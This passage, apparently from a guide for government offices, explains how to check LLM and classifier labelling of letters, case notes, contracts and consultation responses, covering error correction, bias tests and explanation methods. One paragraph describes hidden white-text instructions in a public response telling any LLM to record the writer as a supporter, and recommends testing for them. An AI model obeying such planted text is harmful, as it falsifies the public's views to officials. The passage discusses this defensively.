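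After a fix, the office should run the model on the letters it got wrong, the letters it got right, and some that nobody has used before. This matters because an instruction to ignore figures of speech might also lead the model to ignore "I don't see the point of carrying on".

### Progress notes in child welfare

The Canadian child welfare agency that used a topic model to find recurring goals also tested an LLM on its caseworkers' notes. Moon and colleagues took 100 cases and asked Llama 3.1, in a version small enough to run on an ordinary computer, whether each note showed that someone was working on an activity in the family's plan, such as attending a treatment programme. The lead author labelled all 6,031 notes by hand and consulted two colleagues from the agency on the unclear ones.

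In the table, the false positive rate is the share of irrelevant notes that the LLM marked as relevant to the plan. The false negative rate is the share of relevant notes that it missed.

| Length of case | Kappa | False positive rate (%) | False negative rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 145 days | 0.60 | 26.5 | 13.5 |
| 146 to 232 days | 0.55 | 32.4 | 13.5 |
| 233 to 387 days | 0.40 | 47.0 | 14.6 |
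| 388 days or more | 0.47 | 38.2 | 13.4 |

These rates imply roughly 1,100 false positives and 430 false negatives. The researchers traced most of them to a few causes. Some plans used ordinary words in a professional sense, so when parents had to "develop a safety plan", the LLM marked any note about safety in general. The researchers had replaced people's names with general labels to protect them, so when one particular parent had to do something, the LLM counted anybody who did it. Many of the false negatives came from abbreviations. One note recorded a mental health stay using only a hospital's initials and the name of a form, and the LLM did not connect it with the planned treatment.

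A glossary might fix the errors with professional terms and abbreviations, and labels such as "mother" and "father" would help with the names. A larger LLM would probably interpret more of the abbreviations correctly even without a glossary. The agency could also test the instruction, which told the LLM to summarise each note and then judge the summary, so any detail missing from the summary could not affect the answer.

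None of this would settle the cases that required social work judgement. One plan said that separated parents would work with a family mediator, but the caseworker unwillingly did the mediating instead. The agency's staff thought managers might not count this as following the plan, because mediation isn't a caseworker's job. They also pointed out, however, that caseworkers often go beyond their duties to build trust with a family. Until the agency decides what counts as following the plan, nobody can say whether the LLM's answer is an error.

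Plans also go out of date between the agency's formal reviews, which happen only every six months. For example, a plan might aim for better contact between a parent and child, and then a court puts the parent under house arrest. The notes are then about lawyers and custody, which the plan doesn't mention, but the LLM often still marked such notes as relevant.

The tools did produce a useful signal. In the longest cases, the notes that the LLM marked as about health, conflict or legal trouble increasingly fell outside the plan, which could alert a caseworker that the plan needs rewriting. However, the researchers decided which notes fell outside the plan using their own labels, not the LLM's.

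### Contracts marked for cancellation

In February 2025, President Trump ordered a review of all contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE, the cost-cutting office, built a tool that used an LLM to label contracts "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. ProPublica obtained the tool's code and instructions and asked specialists in AI and government procurement to examine them. The specialists found several faults, most of which a simple check would have caught.

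The tool gave the LLM only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department was already paying for. The LLM was instructed to flag contracts that promoted diversity, but it flagged very few because such details rarely appear in the opening pages. A program could have listed every contract that the tool had cut short by comparing the length of each document with the length of the text sent to the LLM.

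The LLM also put the value of about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000, according to Truthout. Together, the wrong entries would total about $37 billion. Sorting the column would have exposed the repeated figure. The correct values were already in USASpending, a public database, so this step did not need an LLM. Lavingia said that VA staff corrected the values later.

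Unclear instructions were harder to detect from the output. The instructions did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits". Their opening lines, quoted in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, protected computer infrastructure "directly supporting patient care". The LLM still flagged internet connections for VA offices as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". A hospital can hardly work without the internet, but it is unclear whether the internet supports care "directly". If two contract specialists had independently applied the instructions to the same 50 contracts, their disagreements would have revealed the problem before the LLM was used.

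In one case the LLM returned "not found" for every detail of a contract and still labelled it munchable, on the assumption that it covered administrative services. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. A rule that sends a contract to a person whenever key details are missing would have prevented this error.

The tool flagged more than 500 contracts because their tasks were on a list of work that VA staff could supposedly take over, but the department had a hiring freeze at the time. Comparing labels would not have revealed this fault, because the LLM was following its instructions. Staff would have found it when weighing the harm of each error, since that step involves asking what happens after a cancellation.

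ProPublica found that every clarification the developers made in response to past errors dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag. Each change of this kind pushes a model towards flagging more contracts. To balance this, people who knew the services should have reviewed a random sample of the flagged contracts after each change.

Lavingia told ProPublica that he only passed the list to VA employees, with the munchable contracts at the top, and that the department cancelled nothing without human review. Many people inside the department said they could not see who made the final decisions. Democrats on a Senate committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, but ProPublica reports that the department's lists were incomplete and contained errors. Without a record linking each label to a decision, outsiders can't tell how many wrong labels led to a cancellation.

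### How small errors change a total

A model that classifies most responses correctly can still produce an inaccurate total. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 consultation responses (10%) mention cost. A model with a sensitivity (also called recall) of 0.90 finds 900 of them. If its specificity is 0.95, it correctly leaves out 95% of the other 9,000 responses and wrongly labels the remaining 450 as mentioning cost. It therefore reports 1,350 responses about cost, or 13.5%, even though it classifies 94.5% of all responses correctly.

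reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The distortion depends on how common the theme is. With the same model, a theme that appears in 1% of responses would seem to appear in almost 6%, while one that appears in 60% would seem to appear in 56%. If a theme appears in one third of responses, the false alarms and misses cancel out and the total is correct. In a list of themes ranked by frequency, the rare ones will look more important than they are.

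If the office knows the model's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for the true share:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 ÷ 0.85, or 10%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The office has only estimates of the two rates. If it found 10 false alarms among 200 responses that did not mention cost, the real false alarm rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. The corrected share would then be between about 6% and 12%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

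The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same. Suppose the share of responses about cost is still 10% a year later, but the supplier has updated the model and its specificity has fallen to 0.92. The model now labels 16.2% of responses as being about cost. Using last year's error rates, the office would correct this to 13.2% and tell the minister that concern about cost had risen by about a third.

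Error rates can also differ between the groups an office wants to compare, as they do in the child welfare notes. The next table gives the percentage of notes relevant to the family's plan, as implied by the published agreement and error rates. The last column applies the correction to the LLM's figures, using the error rates from the shortest cases throughout.

| Length of case | Labelled by hand | Labelled by the LLM | LLM, corrected |
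|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 145 days | 53 | 58 | 53 |
| 146 to 232 days | 56 | 63 | 60 |
| 233 to 387 days | 61 | 70 | 73 |
| 388 days or more | 45 | 60 | 56 |

In the hand labels, the longest cases had the lowest share of notes relevant to the plan. In the LLM's labels, they had a slightly higher share than the shortest cases, and the correction leaves the groups in the wrong order. The agency wanted to know why some cases ran so long, and an analyst relying on the LLM would have ruled out one of the best explanations, that those families' plans no longer fitted their problems. Correcting each group with its own error rates would recover the shares in the first column, but this requires hand labels from every group. Error rates can also differ in this way with the writers' language or background.

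### Correcting a total with a random sample

Two related methods correct a total without assuming that the error rates are constant. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced one in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proposed the other, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. In both, people label a random sample of the documents, and the analyst uses it to estimate how far off the model's total is. For a simple share, the calculation is:

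estimate = model's share in all documents + (staff's share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose staff label a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 responses. The model finds 70 responses about cost in the sample (14.0%), but staff find 52 (10.4%), because the model wrongly flagged 23 and missed 5. The model's share is 3.6 points too high, so the office subtracts 3.6 from the model's 13.5% for all 10,000 responses and reports 9.9%. This correction works whatever caused the errors, because a random sample contains each kind of error in about the same proportion as the whole collection.

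The staff's hand labels alone give an estimate of 10.4%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, compared with about 2 points for the combined estimate. To match the combined estimate's precision without the model, staff would have to label about 850 responses instead of 500. The gain is worth having, though it is smaller than one might expect from a model with 94.5% accuracy. If the model were much worse, combining the two could widen the margin, and the office would do better to use the hand labels alone.

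Design-based supervised learning gets to the same total by adjusting individual labels, with 1 for a response about cost and 0 for any other. Responses outside the sample keep the model's label. For those in the sample:

adjusted label = model's label + (staff's label − model's label) ÷ chance of selection

Each response had a 5% chance of selection, so the adjusted label for a false alarm that staff caught is 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.05 = −19. The average of all 10,000 adjusted labels is again 9.9%. A label of −19 is meaningless for a single response, so nobody should use adjusted labels to decide individual cases. Their advantage is that an analyst can use them in a regression, for instance to test whether tenants mention cost more often than homeowners. The chance of selection can also vary, so the office can check a larger share of responses from a small group, as long as it records the chance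 of selection for each response.

Both methods depend on a random sample and treat the staff's labels as correct. The office also needs a new sample for each consultation, because the old one shows only how the model erred on the old responses.

### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

An agency usually tries several models and instructions before choosing one, and this choice can affect the result as much as any single model's errors. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 LLMs and varied instructions. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

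The most capable LLMs in the study led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and the small ones for about half. The errors were finding a difference that didn't exist, missing a real one, or getting its direction or size wrong. Newer LLMs would probably do better, since the more accurate ones in the study did, but high accuracy did not remove the problem. Wrong conclusions were more likely when the real difference was small, which is common in policy work. For example, a minister may want to know whether support for a scheme is slightly lower in rural areas.

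An analyst could also deliberately make almost anything look statistically significant by trying a few LLMs and a handful of rewordings of the instruction. A well-meaning analyst can get a wrong result by accident in the same way, by rewording the instruction until the result looks sensible.

Baumann and colleagues also found that common statistical corrections did little to reduce the overall risk, because they produced fewer false findings but missed more real ones. The corrections do remove the model's bias and give a margin of error that reflects the real uncertainty, but with a few hundred hand labels that margin is often too wide to confirm a small difference. An office that needs to detect small differences has to label more documents by hand.

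The accidental version is easy to prevent. The office can choose the model and the instruction by their scores on hand-labelled responses, and write down the choice before looking at the totals. If it also publishes the totals from the models and instructions it rejected, readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

### Responses that no member of the public wrote

A total can mislead even if the model labels every response correctly, because some responses may be fake. In late 2023 the British government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping, and received 118,756 responses. The health department judged that automated programs had produced 90,835 of them, or 76%, and excluded those. In October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study of the excluded responses. The University of Bath's *Study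 documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls the study the first peer-reviewed evidence of bot interference in a public health consultation.

Almost all the excluded responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). If the department had counted the excluded responses, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions.

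The press release credits the researchers with finding the fake responses, but the department had already published the number in early 2024. The department explained in the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) that the data did not fit the path a person filling in the form would follow, and that many responses were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses. Maani and Gilmore could not check this judgement, because the department released the answers but withheld the technical data behind them. Still, the conclusion does not depend on every exclusion being right, because about 17,000 of the excluded responses, nearly one in five, would have to be genuine opposition to produce even a tie.

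The study does not say what technology produced the responses. Newspapers described the programs as AI, but ticking the same boxes 90,000 times does not require AI. The department used a topic model on individuals' comments, and at least two officials reviewed the groups of words it found. The fake responses could not have affected those themes because none of the excluded responses contained written comments. Comparing tick-box answers with written comments is a useful check, because tens of thousands of opponents are unlikely to be real if none of them writes a comment.

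Newer campaigns do include text. In 2026 the tobacco company Philip Morris put up posters in shops linking to a tool that asked customers a few questions and then wrote a response to a European Union consultation on tobacco rules. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* reports that journalists ran some 65,000 responses through AI-detection software, which classed about 30% as AI-written. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), from the anti-smoking group National Committee Against Smoking, puts the share at 35%. Both figures are totals from a classifier, so they need the same correction for errors as any other such total.

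The health department's methods would probably not work here, because the texts can all differ and real people send them from their own phones. Excluding these responses would also be unfair to customers who agree with what they sent, but the responses are not independent opinions. Only one of the eleven concerns customers could choose from favoured stricter rules, according to the National Committee Against Smoking, and in at least 50 cases the tool added arguments the customer had not chosen. Philip Morris denies steering the responses and calls the campaign a legitimate contribution. An agency can report the campaign's responses separately, give the totals with and without them, and consider each argument on its merits however many copies arrive.

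People can also write responses that manipulate the model. A response might include a sentence, perhaps in white letters on a white page, that tells any LLM to record the writer as a supporter. A word list can't follow such an instruction, but someone who knows the list can fill a letter with its words. Before using an LLM on public responses, the agency should add a few such instructions to test documents and check whether the labels change.

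## Does the model serve some groups worse than others?

The letters office's opaque model finds 1,800 of the 2,000 people at risk, so its overall recall is 90%. Recall would be the same whether the 200 misses were spread evenly, giving each at-risk person a one-in-ten chance of being missed, or fell mostly on people who write in a second language.

### How groups differ on the page

A model can treat groups differently even without demographic data. The Department for Transport gives its consultation tool no demographic details, but still considers bias possible. Groups write differently, and an LLM may do worse on language that was rare in its training text. Someone using a second language might write "I am not having food since Tuesday". Someone who dictates letters because of a disability may send a page without punctuation and full of transcription errors. Someone with a chronic illness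 may write that they are "out of spoons", meaning out of energy.

When the texts are case notes, the way officials write them also matters. Field, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, studied 3.1 million notes from one US county. Notes about Black families more often used "whooped" where other notes used "spanked", partly because caseworkers quoted the families, sometimes in African American English. Earlier research had found that software for detecting offensive language wrongly flags this dialect more often.

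Bias can also come from the labels a model learns from. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) reports that people who label texts without enough context can introduce racial bias. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaire and colleagues, 2022) found that caseworkers' biases had become part of the scores in a structured risk assessment for child welfare.

### Measuring a gap

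To look for a gap, the office calculates its usual measures for each group and compares them. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 people at risk write in English as a second language.

| | Second-language writers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 200 | 1,800 |
| Found | 140 | 1,660 |
| Recall | 70% | 92% |
| Letters from people not at risk | 8,000 | 90,000 |
| False alarms | 200 | 1,000 |
| False alarm rate | 2.5% | 1.1% |
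| F1 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The model misses three in ten at-risk people who write in a second language, compared with about one in thirteen other at-risk writers. This gap in missed cases matters most when a flag leads to help, but if a flag leads to a fraud investigation, the gap in false alarms matters most.

F1 is the least useful of the three for comparing groups. It can be equal for two groups even when the model misses more people in one and raises more false alarms in the other. It also depends on how common the label is in each group. If recall is 90% and the false alarm rate is 1% in both groups, F1 is 0.75 for a group where 2% of people are at risk and 0.90 for one where 10% are.

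### Changing only the gender

A gap between groups doesn't show what caused it, since their letters may differ in length or subject. A paired test removes those differences. The office takes a real letter, makes a copy that differs only in the writer's name or gender, and runs the model on both. The model passes if the two outputs match, apart from the random variation that LLMs show between runs.

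Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with social workers' descriptions of 617 older people receiving care from a London council. An LLM corrected the spelling, then wrote a version with the gender swapped. Rickman kept only pairs whose sentences matched in number and length, and left out texts that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries.

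Two of the models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, were from 2024. The table shows how often their summaries used words from three lists.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

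Gemma's summaries used 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women, although the originals were identical. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. An agency that read only one of these results would judge LLM summaries safe or unsafe in this respect depending on which model it read about.

The difference for one person could be larger than the average. In one pair of summaries, Gemma described the man as having a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility, but the matching woman as independent "despite her limitations". In another, it listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but referred to the woman's "health complications". Rickman searched all the summaries for diagnoses that were not in the originals and found only 18, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out about women.

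BART, the network in DWP's letter scanner, also showed some differences between women and men. Its summaries described women's decisions as "unwise" 12 times and men's five times. That difference is not statistically significant, but the word could still affect how a social worker treats one of those women. DWP uses BART to sort letters, not to summarise them, so the result isn't evidence against the scanner, but it is a reason to test it.

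The measuring tools need a paired test too. Rickman planned to use three programs that score how positive a text is, but dropped one because it scored the original descriptions differently when only the gender changed.

The 2024 models were small, and Rickman did not test whether social workers would offer women less care after reading the summaries. Still, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of research on medical uses, reports that 15 of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias found it. That share may be high partly because researchers publish positive results more readily.

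A paired test that changes "Mrs" to "Mr" measures only how the stated gender affects the model's output. If women tend to describe pain differently from men, and the model misreads their descriptions, the test will not detect the error.

### Names in child protection notes

Field and colleagues found clearer evidence of bias in finding names in case files than in scoring families for risk, although finding names seems harmless by comparison. They took clients' names from the county's records and, for the names that appeared in the notes, checked how many each tool recognised as a person's name. The table covers full names in notes on open cases.

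| Tool | Black clients' names found (%) | White clients' names found (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 72.9 | 78.0 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| NLTK | 78.6 | 83.2 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Larger network, first training set | 94.7 | 96.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Larger network, second training set | 97.2 | 98.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The most accurate tool has the smallest percentage-point gap between Black and white clients, but it misses Black clients' names two and a half times as often as white clients' names. The percentage-point gap matters more for counting how many people a tool fails, and on that measure a county should choose the most accurate tool. The ratio shows that its remaining errors are less evenly distributed than the other tools' errors.

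The tools tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as "Precious". An earlier test of names alone, *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (2019), found that leading tools almost always mistook "Charlotte" for a place. These errors could affect where a child lives after a court orders the child's removal from home. A caseworker may search years of notes for a relative who could take the child in, and if the tool misses a grandmother's name, the child may be placed with strangers.

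Field and colleagues added words from past notes to a risk model that predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. They found little evidence that this increased racial disparities. Across all 14,417 test cases, the gap in false alarm rates between Black and white children fell from 1.1 percentage points to 0.4. But only 4,133 of those cases had any notes, and among them the gap rose from 2.7 points to 6.2. With the notes, the model also missed fewer of the Black children who were later removed, so the effect on Black children was mixed. An agency should check the cases in which the text was actually used, because an average over all cases can hide a change in those cases.

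### Interviews with refugees

Uneven errors can also reverse a research finding. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) used 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had labelled 789 of the interviews by hand. The paper compared three LLMs with 19 small models trained on those labels, each of which detected one code, such as religious hopes or low ambitions for education.

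The next test was whether an interviewee's traits, including refugee status, sex, education and income, could predict each model's errors, which they couldn't if the errors were random. The trained models failed this test on one code in 19, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold, while the LLMs failed it on many.

The sociologists found low educational ambitions more often among refugees than among their neighbours, and no clear difference between parents of boys and parents of girls. ChatGPT's labels showed no clear difference between refugees and their neighbours, but significantly more low ambitions among parents of boys. An aid agency relying on ChatGPT would have missed the difference between refugees and their neighbours, and acted on a false difference between parents of boys and parents of girls.

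The LLMs were GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, all now far behind the best, and they were given machine translations. A current LLM would make fewer errors, but the name-finding tools show that even fewer errors can still affect some groups more than others. The trained models also had an advantage because the same sociologists labeled both the training data and the test data. If the sociologists misread refugees, the trained models would have repeated the mistake and been marked correct.

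The Department for Transport notes that a later version of the study found no consistent pattern across groups, codes and models. This makes the problem harder to fix, because an agency can't apply one standard correction for refugees or for women.

### Two official tests that found no gap

Both British consultation tools have had a test for bias, and neither test found a difference of practical importance.

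The Incubator for AI compared Consult's labels with reviewers' corrections in the consultation on disability benefits. F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition, 0.815 for those who did not, and 0.808 for those who preferred not to say. The Incubator also checked whether the list of themes left out disabled people's views. Reviewers chose "none of the above" for 4.41% of disabled people's responses and 4.39% of other people's. The rate was 5.80% for those who preferred not to say, which is about a third higher but a difference of only 1.4 points.

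With tens of thousands of responses, chance is not a serious worry, but the reviewers saw Consult's labels before correcting them and may have missed errors. Suppose the tool gets 30% of disabled people's responses wrong and 20% of everyone else's, and reviewers notice half the errors in each group. The published error rates would be 15% and 10%, so the gap would shrink but remain visible. To hide it, reviewers would have to notice only a third of the errors in disabled people's responses and half of those in everyone else's. That could happen if the writing the tool mislabels is also hard for a reviewer to check in 19 seconds. The result therefore makes a large gap between the two groups unlikely, but it would be better evidence if reviewers labelled a few hundred responses from each group without seeing Consult's labels.

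It also covers only one broad division. "Disabled" includes people with back pain who write fluently and people with learning disabilities who write with difficulty. The tool could work badly for the second group without changing the average much.

The Department for Transport avoided the first problem by using blind labels in its test, which covered 3,612 responses from about 1,200 people who each answered three questions. The department calculated F1 for each response and ran a regression, which estimates how much the score changes with each characteristic when the others stay the same. Age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language together explained almost none of the variation. Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents scored about three points higher than white respondents, but this difference was not consistent across questions and measures.

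The estimate for people whose main language is not English was one point lower, with a margin of roughly four points either way, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a disadvantage of about five points. All the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so even those with another main language could manage written tasks in English. The test probably left out the people whose writing the tool is most likely to get wrong.

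Only seven respondents had no formal qualifications and 11 were 70 or older. The department acknowledges that it could not analyse these groups. It put the seven in the same category as people with GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at 16, so readers can learn almost nothing about them from that category's result.

### How many responses a test needs

An agency can work out in advance how large a gap its test could detect. For two groups of equal size, the number of responses needed from each is:

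n = 2 × (2.8 × s ÷ gap)²

Here s is the standard deviation, or how much scores vary from one response to the next. The 2.8 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, with a 5% risk of a false finding if no gap exists. The department's results imply that s is about 0.25 for F1. To detect a five-point gap, the agency needs 2 × (2.8 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05)², or 392 responses from each group.

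The seven people without qualifications gave at most 21 answers. Even against a very large comparison group, 21 answers could reliably reveal only a gap of about 15 points or more (2.8 × 0.25 ÷ √21).

Finding a gap in recall takes more work, because only letters from people at risk count. The model either finds such a letter or misses it, so s is about 0.33 when recall is between 85% and 90%. The formula then gives a sample of nearly 700 people at risk per group. If 2% of letters come from people at risk, staff would have to read about 35,000 letters from each group. The letters office receives only 200 letters a year from second-language writers at risk, so it would need three and a half years of letters. It would also have to know which people are writing in a second language. Government staff can ask this on a consultation form, but for letters the office might have to rely on other records,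 such as requests for an interpreter.

A paired test needs fewer letters because it compares two versions of each letter. Suppose the office takes 300 letters from people at risk and has second-language speakers rewrite them in their own English. The model flags 270 of the originals. After the rewriting, it misses 24 of those but flags 6 that it had missed before, so recall falls from 90% to 84%. The margin of error on this six-point drop is about 3.5 points. With 300 unrelated letters from each group, the margin would be more than five points, and the office could barely distinguish the drop from chance.

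The rewritten letters have to be realistic, and asking an LLM to write "bad English" would probably produce a caricature. The office should also check that the rewriting changed no facts. It can use the same method for dialect or dictated letters, but should still compare real letters from each group as they accumulate.

### The same faults in readable models

Word lists and linear classifiers can fail the same groups. A list with "spanked" but not "whooped" would miss more of the notes that quote Black families. A classifier trained on letters that staff flagged will learn to miss the kinds of letters that staff overlooked. NLTK's name-finder, a linear classifier, had a gap more than twice as large as those of the two larger networks.

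A linear classifier does let an official trace a gap to particular words. The difference between two groups' average scores is exactly the sum, over all words, of:

weight × (share of group A's texts with the word − share of group B's texts with the word)

The word "bus" was more common in the county's notes about Black families. Suppose a classifier that scores notes for risk gives "bus" a weight of +0.5, and the word appears in 12% of notes about Black families and 4% of notes about white families. "Bus" then adds 0.5 × 0.08, or 0.04, to the gap in average scores. An official can rank every word by how much it adds to the gap and ask whether it is a fair reason for a higher score. "No food" might add more than "bus" and still be a fair reason, because it describes a need.

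To see that "bus" is a problem, the official needs to know both its weight and how often each group's notes contain it, which takes the same demographic records as any other test. Removing the word may not be enough, because when the office retrains the classifier without "bus", the weight may move to "stop" or "rides". The office therefore has to measure the gap again after retraining.

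## Do explanations of an opaque model show how it decided?

With a linear classifier, an official can find a suspect word like "bus" by reading the weights. People can't read a deep network's weights this way, so the official needs a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method or the model itself accounts for the output afterwards. The explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

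Users of the Department for Transport's consultation tool liked its written rationales. A rationale is useful if it helps a reader judge whether a label is defensible. But the reader can only compare it with the response, and can't see how the model chose the label. If a coin toss had given the label "cost" to a response that complains about fares, an LLM could still write a good rationale for that label. The users' approval is therefore evidence that the rationales are plausible, but not that they are faithful to how the model decided.

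### Giving each word a score

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its effect on the output. One of the best-known methods is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain one output at a time. For a letter, it works like this:

1. Make thousands of copies of the letter, each with some words removed at random.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy and record the probability it gives.
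3. Fit a linear model to those probabilities, using only a few words and giving more influence to copies that are close to the original.

The weights in the linear model are the scores. Another method uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the words to an empty letter one at a time and records how much each one changes the probability. A word's Shapley value is the average change it makes across every possible order of adding the words.

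Suppose a letter consists of just two words, "no food", and an opaque model gives these probabilities that the writer is at risk.

| Words left in the letter | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| no | 0.10 |
| food | 0.20 |
| no food | 0.90 |

The two words can be added in either order. If "no" comes first, it adds nothing, and "food" then adds 0.80. If "food" comes first, it adds 0.10, and "no" then adds 0.70. Each word's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is 0.35 for "no" and 0.45 for "food". The two values sum to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

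For LIME, suppose the full letter counts three times, each copy with one word missing counts twice, and the empty copy counts once. The linear model that fits best is:

probability ≈ −0.20 + 0.45 (if "no" is present) + 0.55 (if "food" is present)

A third method is simply to delete one word and see how far the probability falls.

| Method | Score of "no" | Score of "food" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.35 | 0.45 |
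| LIME | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Deleting one word | 0.70 | 0.80 |

All three calculations are correct, and they differ because they measure different things. None of them shows the most important fact, which is that neither word has much effect without the other. But we can at least tell that LIME's straight-line formula fits this model badly, because it gives the empty letter an impossible probability of −0.20. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and reporting it with the explanation.

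The table of four probabilities is a better explanation than any of the scores, but a letter with 20 different words would need a table of more than a million rows. Exact Shapley values require the same table, so software such as SHAP, a popular tool, usually approximates them from samples. Sampling makes the scores less certain, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users of LIME not to overlook this. An official can roughly gauge the uncertainty by running the tool twice on the same letter. Sampling can also be expensive. At 5,000 copies per letter, explaining 3,000 flags from a rented LLM would take 15 million paid requests.

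### Testing the scores

The simplest test of faithfulness is to delete the words with the highest scores and run the model again. If this lowers a letter's probability from 0.90 to 0.25, while deleting the same number of other words lowers it only to 0.85, the high-scoring words evidently matter. If the probability hardly changes, the scores may still be right. For example, a letter might contain both "no food" and "haven't eaten since Tuesday", and either could be enough for a flag. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem with decision trees, which classify a text by a series of yes-or-no questions. A method that removed one word at a time did poorly on them because removing a single word often had no effect.

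Deletion is also a lenient test of LIME, since LIME derives its scores from deletions. A harder test is to explain a model whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, then treated them as black boxes. LIME recovered over 90% of the words the classifiers used. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but an LLM responds to word order and context in ways those classifiers could not.

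Comparing several methods can expose an unreliable explanation. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, found that methods often disagree about which features matter, and that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered this in their daily work. When methods disagree, practitioners have little evidence about which to trust, according to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). Agreement is only mildly reassuring, since all three methods above rank "food" over "no" but none shows that the words work together.

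A method can also produce convincing explanations that have almost nothing to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network. They erased what the network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, then checked whether the highlights changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which left no real connection between image and label to learn.

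Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave nearly the same highlights before and after randomising the network's weights. Their highlights resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. A viewer seeing the outline of a bird would probably think the network had recognised the bird. Two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test because their highlights changed when the weights did.

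A method that fails this test may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object in the trained network but not in a random one, so it passed. Because the result depends on the task, an agency should run the test on its own kind of document. It needs a copy of the model, since a customer who rents an LLM can't change its weights. The test is most useful for tools that use a network's internal numbers, because LIME and Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs and would normally change when the weights do.

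### Rudin's objection and the faults that LIME found

Rudin objects that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary. That is true if the explanation covers every possible letter. The four-row table above matches the model perfectly, but only for one letter, so it can't replace the model for other letters. The objection is therefore much stronger against a simple model meant to explain how the black box works in general.

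Rudin's example is COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores, and claimed that they depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model summarised a pattern in the scores without showing how COMPAS calculated them. Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Those names would also describe LIME's scores more accurately.

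An explanation can leave out too much even when it is correct. Rudin shows highlights for an image of a husky that are almost the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The highlights show which part of the image the network uses, but not how it uses that part. Similarly, the words "my son" in a housing letter might get a high score, and the official would still not know whether the model treated the child as a sign of need or as someone who could help.

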